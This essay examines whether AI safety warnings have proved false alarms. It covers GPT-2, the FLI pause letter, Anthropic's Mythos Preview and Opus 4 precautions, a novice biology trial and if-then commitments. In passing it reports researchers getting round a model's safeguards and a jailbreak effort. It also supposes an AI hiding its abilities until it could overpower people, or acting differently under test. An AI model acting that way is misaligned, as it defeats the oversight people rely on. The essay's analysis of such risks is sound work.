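If false alarms about AI were common, examples should be easy to find. A writer who supports AI safety work kept seeing accusations of false alarms that cited none. Around the end of 2024, the writer asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had since proved false. The writer also checked several published versions of the accusation, and none cited such a prediction.

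No reply met the standard. Some people brought up GPT-2, and others pointed out that OpenAI had delayed it over misinformation and similar misuse. Still others named Yudkowsky, who thinks an AI could rapidly improve itself and overpower humanity but has repeatedly refused to say when. The writer admitted that this refusal may be either to Yudkowsky's credit or "a ginormous cop-out".

The replies that came closest were about regulation. In 2023 The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, classed models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ FLOP as able to threaten humanity's existence if their goals went seriously wrong. It wanted their developers to undergo outside audits and to stop developing or withdraw any model they could not prove "absolutely trustworthy". Meta had already released a model above the lower limit, Llama 2-70B, for anyone to download. Another reply claimed that the protest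 group StopAI had demanded the deletion of every model above 10²³ FLOP, because any of them might suddenly cause human extinction, and had later removed the demand from its website. The writer could not confirm this but did not find it surprising.

The writer conceded that some of these limits were unworkably low and that proposals like them make people less willing to listen, but insisted that a proposed rule is not a prediction. That is true, but a rule for models above 10²³ FLOP implies that such models might be dangerous enough to need it. This implied claim is easier to check than FLI's claims because the rule covers a defined set of models, and anyone has been able to download one since 2023. More than three years without a catastrophe is strong evidence against the view that models of that size were likely to cause one, but much weaker evidence against a rule meant to guard against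 a very small chance of one. StopAI's demand, if the reply described it accurately, comes closest to an actual false alarm.

The search method was weak. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, most of the writer's followers already agreed with the writer, and the person who set the standard also decided whether a reply met it. People also delete embarrassing statements, so a search that starts after the fact will miss some. It would be better to collect both good and bad warnings from a fixed period and have people on both sides score them by criteria they agreed on beforehand.

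Such a search would probably find some poor forecasts, like Max Tegmark's suggestion in September 2023 that AGI was very close. But that forecast was about when the technology would arrive, not about a catastrophe.

The writer did accept a deadline. If AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared within ten years, by about the start of 2035, the writer thinks it will be fair to say that the AI safety community cried wolf. Few people on either side have committed to anything so definite.

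### The critics' best arguments

The critics have a serious case even without the misquotation and the invented deadline. They can argue that a company doesn't withhold its own work without a reason, so by holding GPT-2 back, OpenAI implied that misuse was likely and near, and that this implication was wrong on both counts.

The critics are right that OpenAI's warning was about the near future. A short delay makes sense as protection only if some of the harm might occur during it, so withholding GPT-2 until November 2019 would have prevented nothing if OpenAI had expected no misuse before 2021. OpenAI's remark that the threat was less immediate than it had thought, and Clark's later admission about timing, confirm that this inference was fair.

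Their argument about "likely" is weaker, because a precaution that does little harm can be worthwhile even against an improbable threat. But the further away the misuse is, the more likely it has to be to justify a short delay. Suppose a delay does 2 percent as much harm as the misuse would. If the delay could prevent all of the misuse, it is worthwhile when the probability of misuse is above 2 percent. If only a fifth of the misuse would fall within the delay, the threshold rises to 10 percent. So if OpenAI thought misuse was both distant and improbable, it can justify the delay only by what it hoped to learn.

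OpenAI said that withholding GPT-2 would give people time to prepare. FLI gave the same reason for its six-month pause, which it wanted used for writing safety rules. People can sensibly write rules well before a danger arrives, so the letter implies less about how soon the danger was expected than the withholding of GPT-2 does.

Critics also argue that a warning deserves no credit if nothing could prove it wrong. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this case against Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are hardly neutral, since by their own account critics say their work will destroy the world, but the principle is sound and applies to OpenAI and FLI too. OpenAI deserves no credit for foresight because it could "imagine" spam, nor does FLI for saying that AI "can" pose profound risks.

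If no outcome could contradict a warning, a year without a disaster can't contradict it either. A critic can therefore call FLI's claim that AI "can pose profound risks" unfalsifiable or a false alarm, but not both. Most of the critics here would do better to call it unfalsifiable, because that is a real fault in how FLI wrote its letter, and the criticism doesn't depend on what has happened since.

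Defenders of the GPT-2 decision often cite phishing and fake accounts that people produced with later models. The critics' last argument is that anyone who counts these in favour of the warning must also count the years in which little happened against it.

This is right. Broadening OpenAI's list to cover all language models and many years lets a defender count more hits, but hardly anyone disagrees with the broader list, so each hit is weak evidence for the defender and each miss would be stronger evidence for a sceptic. Suppose the defender would have given phishing with some language model a 95 percent chance over a certain period, and the sceptic 80 percent. When it happens, it favours the defender by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2 to 1. If it had not happened, that would have favoured the sceptic by 0.20/0.05, or 4 to 1.

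Critics have to follow the same rule. If they count the uneventful months of 2019 against OpenAI's warning about "systems like GPT-2", they can't ignore what people did with ChatGPT. Those who count the years since 2023 against the pause letter also have to say now what kind of accident, in 2027 or later, would count in its favour.

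## How a precautionary call can be written so that it can fail

People who decide to withhold a model can publish the claims behind the decision, which can be true or false even though the decision itself can't. Anthropic partly did this on 7 April 2026, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. It based the decision on what the model could already do, so outsiders could start checking its claims within weeks, without waiting to see whether a disaster followed.

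### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos Preview

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It said its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, such as Apple and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix their vulnerabilities before attackers had anything similar.

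Finding a software flaw is different from exploiting it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of exploitation at Anthropic. The company's next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test left out some of Firefox's usual protections, so these attacks might not have worked against a real user.

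Carlini and colleagues could not publish most of their evidence, because over 99 percent of the flaws were still unfixed. For some of these flaws, they published a hash, a short code computed from a document. Nobody can work out the document from its hash, but once the document is public, anyone can check that it matches the hash and so has not changed since the hash was published. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. They admitted that, until then, readers could not know whether the documents described real flaws.

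They were much vaguer about the future. They expected defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, after a transition that "may be tumultuous", but they gave no date for either forecast.

### What outsiders found

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking tests into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. Some sceptics had argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as good and caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI found that some of the scores these sceptics compared came from an early version of Mythos Preview, and others came from tests too easy to tell the two models apart.

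Most of those tests measure how well a model exploits flaws, and the evidence on finding them was less clear. In May, 21 large organisations disclosed 262 percent more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of the model. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on the search. Mythos Preview reported five problems in curl, a heavily checked software library, but the maintainers confirmed only one as a vulnerability and rated it low severity.

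Anthropic's claim about exploitation therefore held up, while its claim of a leap in finding flaws remains uncertain. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) called exploitation a primary reason for restricting the model. Carlini and colleagues had already stressed exploitation on the day of the announcement, which suggests that this reason was not chosen in hindsight.

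The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested Mythos Preview and called it "a step up over previous frontier models" in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. According to the journalist Tom Quinn, however, AISI could not determine whether the model could do meaningful damage to well-defended systems.

One of Anthropic's claims, about how accurately its model rated the severity of flaws, apparently did not hold up. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of 198 cases. If that rate held for the remaining findings, they wrote, they would have over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. In an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) on 22 May, Anthropic said that reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, had checked 1,752 flaws that the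 model had rated high or critical. About 91 percent were real, but only 62 percent deserved the rating. Applying the 62 percent rate to all 6,202 such flaws in open-source software still leaves nearly 3,900, so the estimate of "thousands" holds despite the lower accuracy.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the model's severity ratings with those the software's own maintainers gave the same findings. The model rated 91.5 percent of the findings high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way.

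The restriction was meant to give defenders time for repairs, so it can also be judged by how many they made. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 271 flaws while testing the model. Elsewhere repairs were slow. Nearly five months after the launch, Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, but Garrity counted only 202 repairs in its public ledger. Anthropic has since raised its own count to 629. The record of repairs is still better evidence than OpenAI's defenders have for 2019, because it lists particular flaws that somebody fixed during the delay, though it doesn't show that attackers would otherwise have used them.

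### How critics and defenders read it

The security expert Bruce Schneier called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and objected that Anthropic withheld the details and just said "trust us". *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, criticised Anthropic's 244-page technical document on the model for giving no count of newly discovered flaws. A sceptic quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* said the announcement "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders could not evaluate the model.

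On the other side, the programmer Simon Willison wrote on the day of the announcement that the restriction "sounds necessary to me". Zvi thought in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model was about what one would expect from its size and date, but scary enough at hacking to need the restriction. The podcast host Rob Wiblin reconsidered his alarmed video in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* and gave a 50 percent chance that people had overstated the danger.

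Many of these views are compatible. Schneier disputes the claim about finding flaws, which Epoch AI left open. Zvi can defend the restriction without thinking the model broke any trend. Wiblin gave an honest number, but nobody can score it until someone defines what counts as overstating.

Anthropic had also promised a public report within 90 days, which gave critics a date for checking whether it had followed through. In *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing Independent Security Assessment* (2026), flyingpenguin used that promise to set 6 July as a checkpoint, and advised companies not to pay extra for the model's security skills before independent verification. Anthropic published its first update after 45 days, with counts of flaws found and repaired.

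### What the June release tested

In April, Anthropic made a wider release conditional on safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs. On 22 May it wrote that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards. Eighteen days later it released Fable 5 to the public and called the new safeguards "robust enough for a general release".

The work may have been nearly finished in May, or commercial pressure may have lowered the standard. Outsiders can't easily tell, because Anthropic had never said what test the safeguards had to pass. At the release, it reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works for a wide range of requests, although AISI had made progress towards one. If Anthropic had named those 1,000 hours as the pass mark in April, the release would have followed from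 a test set in advance.

When a user asks Fable 5 for help with hacking, a weaker model answers, so Bloomberg Government's headline, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), is accurate. Because the public did not get the ability that Anthropic had withheld in April, a summer without incident under Fable 5 is little evidence about whether an unprotected version would have caused harm.

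The release did test whether the safeguards worked. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government imposed export controls on 12 June after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round some of the safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

### When a developer cannot rule out a danger

A year earlier, in May 2025, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against biological misuse, although it had not established that the model needed them. Under the company's policy, a model needs them if it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explained that its previous model had been clearly below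 this threshold. Opus 4 did better on related tests, and some outside testers found it unlike any model they had tried, so Anthropic could no longer rule out that it had crossed the threshold.

"We cannot rule it out" is a claim about evidence, and it would be false if Anthropic already had a result that excluded the danger. But some doubt nearly always remains, so a developer could keep saying it for years. Anthropic wrote that it might switch the protections off if further testing cleared the model, but it did not say when the tests would finish or what result would be enough.

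The precaution had fairly small drawbacks, though. The main addition was a set of classifiers, programs that scan requests and answers and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. They raised computing costs moderately and sometimes blocked innocent questions. Because the possible loss was so much larger, Anthropic could sensibly act on even a small probability of it. Anthropic also wanted practice with the protections before a later model clearly needed them, which was a reason to start even if Opus 4 was harmless.

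### A trial with 153 novices

That summer, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work of this kind (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The participants worked for eight weeks in a real laboratory, without human guidance, on harmless tasks that resemble steps in building a virus. To succeed on the main measure, a participant had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus.

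Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) managed all three. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69 percent against 55) and got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

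Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues could use Opus 4 with the safety classifiers switched off, so the trial is evidence about what the model could do without Anthropic's precaution. But participants could also use models from Google and OpenAI, and received newer models partway through, so the trial can't show what Opus 4 contributed by itself.

The result makes it less likely that Opus 4 was a great help to an average beginner, but it can't show that the May decision was wrong. The trial began in late June, so Anthropic could not have used it. The participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The trial also produced only nine successes, and Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds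 of success. A standard calculation suggests that the trial would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

Even the largest trial of its kind could not rule out a doubling. It is also unclear whether a doubling would matter, because Anthropic never said how much help was "significant".

The choice of test matters as much as its size. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. Someone judging Opus 4's protections by that study would probably keep them, but might not if they used the laboratory trial instead.

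Anthropic could have written this in May 2025: "We will switch these protections off if, by 31 May 2026, a laboratory trial with at least 320 novices in each group shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the unprotected model less than doubles their success rate." The protections would have stayed on under that rule, because the actual trial was too small and its range of plausible effects included more than a doubling, but sceptics would have known what kind of trial could get them switched off.

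The trial also included a forecast that failed. Before the results were known, biology experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would succeed. That meant about 21 people in the AI group, but only four succeeded. Anyone can measure the error because the forecast gave numbers for a defined test.

### If-then commitments

A rule like the one above is an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated action if a test gives a stated result. In an influential 2024 essay on the idea, Holden Karnofsky used the example of a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The developer of such a model must make sure that users can't easily access that ability, delaying the release if necessary.

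Such a commitment is attractive because people can accept it without agreeing on how likely the danger is. They only have to agree on which test result would worry them all. Someone who thinks the ability is decades away can accept the commitment, expecting never to have to act on it, while someone who expects the ability next year gets a promise of action.

Anthropic's September 2023 policy was an early version, and Google, OpenAI and other companies now have their own. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, the companies test models for abilities such as helping novices make biological weapons or copying themselves without permission, and promise to withhold any model that looks too risky until adequate protections are in place. US law required none of this when the essay appeared in 2025.

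An if-then commitment can be visibly broken, even though it isn't a forecast, if the specified result occurs and the promised action doesn't follow. With Opus 4, Anthropic did more than the wording of its commitment required, because it acted before it knew whether the model had crossed the threshold.

The weakness of a company's promise is that the company can rewrite it. In 2023 Anthropic committed to defining its next level of protections, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. According to the essay, when Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3, its policy at the time contained no public definition of ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anyone relying on the original promise could reasonably feel cheated, even though Anthropic had published the revision.

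In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The organisers of a public statement against the company criticised that decision in November. A reasonable argument against pausing alone is that if competitors carry on, the company gives up its position and the danger may hardly change. But a company can know this before it makes the promise. It could commit to pause only if named competitors do too, a weaker promise that it is more likely to keep.

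A commitment would be harder to abandon if it included a rule for changing it. Carlini and colleagues did this on a small scale. They expected that human reviewers might one day be unable to check every flaw the model found, and promised to announce any change to the process before making it. A developer could similarly promise that a weaker policy will apply only to models whose training has not yet begun, so that it could not relax the rule just as a finished model was about to trigger it.

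### The two calls rewritten

The versions below are an exercise. Neither OpenAI nor FLI wrote them, and the probabilities are invented. Each version includes the fields a forecast needs and a date on which the precaution ends unless someone renews it.

| | GPT-2, 14 February 2019 | Pause letter, 22 March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| **Precaution** | OpenAI withholds the full model | Laboratories stop training systems above the limit for six months |
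| **Event** | One campaign sends or posts at least 10,000 deceptive texts written by the model | One incident kills at least 100 people or does $10 billion of damage, because an AI system disobeyed its operators or helped an attacker |
| **System** | The full GPT-2, or a full-size copy by someone else | Any system trained with more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| **Date** | Within six months of anyone making the model free to download | Before 22 March 2028 |
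| **Probability** | 10 percent | 5 percent |
| **Conditions** | Lapses if nobody publishes such a model by the end of 2020 | Lapses if all leading laboratories complete the pause by the end of 2023 |
| **Resolution criteria** | A platform, public agency or university publishes the evidence; tests don't count | Two people chosen by FLI, two by its critics and a fifth chosen by those four decide from official investigations |
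| **Precaution ends** | 14 August 2019, unless OpenAI publishes new evidence for renewing it | 22 September 2023, unless FLI says which safety rules remain unfinished and why |

Nobody can score a conditional warning if everyone heeds it. The GPT-2 forecast avoids this problem because its six months begin whenever a full-size version of the model becomes public, even if OpenAI withholds its own. They would have begun in late August 2019, when the two students at Brown released theirs. Max Weiss's thousand comments to a government website would not have counted, since he was running a test with the smallest model. Neither OpenAI nor Jack Clark has described a campaign that would have counted, so the forecast would probably have resolved as "no".

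OpenAI promised in 2019 to discuss its decision again after six months. In the rewritten version, OpenAI would also have to release the model if it had nothing new to say by then.

The limit in the pause letter relies on estimates of how much computation GPT-4 took, which FLI did not have at the time. With this wording, neither critics nor FLI's supporters could have claimed in 2026 that the forecast had been settled in their favor, because its deadline is more than a year away.

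At such low probabilities, a "no" on either forecast would still be weak evidence. Both organisations could have made a clearer failure possible by giving probabilities for the beliefs behind the precaution, some of which they held more confidently. OpenAI could have given an 80 percent chance that an outside group would publish a full-size copy by the end of 2019. FLI could have given an 80 percent chance that some laboratory would train a system above the limit during the proposed pause. An outside group did publish a copy in that time, and Google probably did train a system above the limit during those months. If no laboratory had been close to the limit, FLI would have had to admit that its pause would not have stopped anyone.

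### Ridicule, missing signs and disagreement

Specific forecasts give critics something to ridicule. *Are AI safetyists crying wolf?* reports a search for failed predictions of AI catastrophe and advises advocates of AI safety to make fewer of these forecasts. This is sensible advice for anyone who only has a hunch. Even a very good forecaster who issues ten warnings at 10 percent can expect about nine not to come true, and a hostile journalist could write about each one.

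Leaving out a deadline didn't protect FLI, however, because critics supplied their own. If the letter had set a deadline of 2028, any reader could have seen that mocking it in 2023 was premature.

Forecasting as a group can also spread the embarrassment of being wrong. When the survey for the novice trial turned out badly wrong, the error was in the group's average and not tied to one person's reputation. An organisation could also seal its exact forecasts by publishing hashes of them, as Anthropic did for software flaws, and then reveal them all on a fixed day. It would need a rule against dropping the bad ones, like the one for Anthropic's ledger, from which Anthropic says it never removes a hash. Outsiders can then see which entries are still unrevealed. In June VulnCheck, Garrity's company, counted ten such findings that were more than 90 days old. But a sealed forecast can't persuade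 anyone to take a precaution before it is revealed, so this method only helps people judge the forecaster later.

Some disasters might give no measurable warning, which makes calls to prevent them harder to test. If an AI system could hide its abilities until it was strong enough to overpower people, the years before the disaster would look safe. Anyone who asked for an earlier accident as proof would be asking for something that wouldn't happen if the theory were true.

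People who hold such a view can still say which of its steps they expect to see in tests. For example, they might predict that by a certain date, models will often behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. If that failed to happen, the theory would lose support, though a determined believer could reply that the models were hiding this too. Someone who would accept no result as evidence against the danger may still be right, but has to persuade people by argument rather than a track record. An end date is useful even here, because those who want to renew the precaution would have to show that its benefits still outweigh its harms, including whatever people have had to give up because of it.

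The third difficulty is that any single probability would misrepresent most of the 30,000 people who signed FLI's letter. Moshe Vardi signed it despite disagreeing with almost every line, and experts' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differ by a factor of nearly 50, if not more.

FLI could have asked each signatory for the probability of the same defined event and published the median and range, without requiring them to agree on a number. More simply, it could have asked them to agree only that the probability was above some minimum. James Koppel, who would forbid powerful AI at a 1 percent risk of extinction, could have signed "at least 1 percent" alongside someone who believed the risk was 50 percent. Many people would have left the question blank, and some would have declined to sign because of it. FLI would have had fewer famous names, but readers would have known how many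 signatories were predicting a disaster and how many just wanted developers to slow down.
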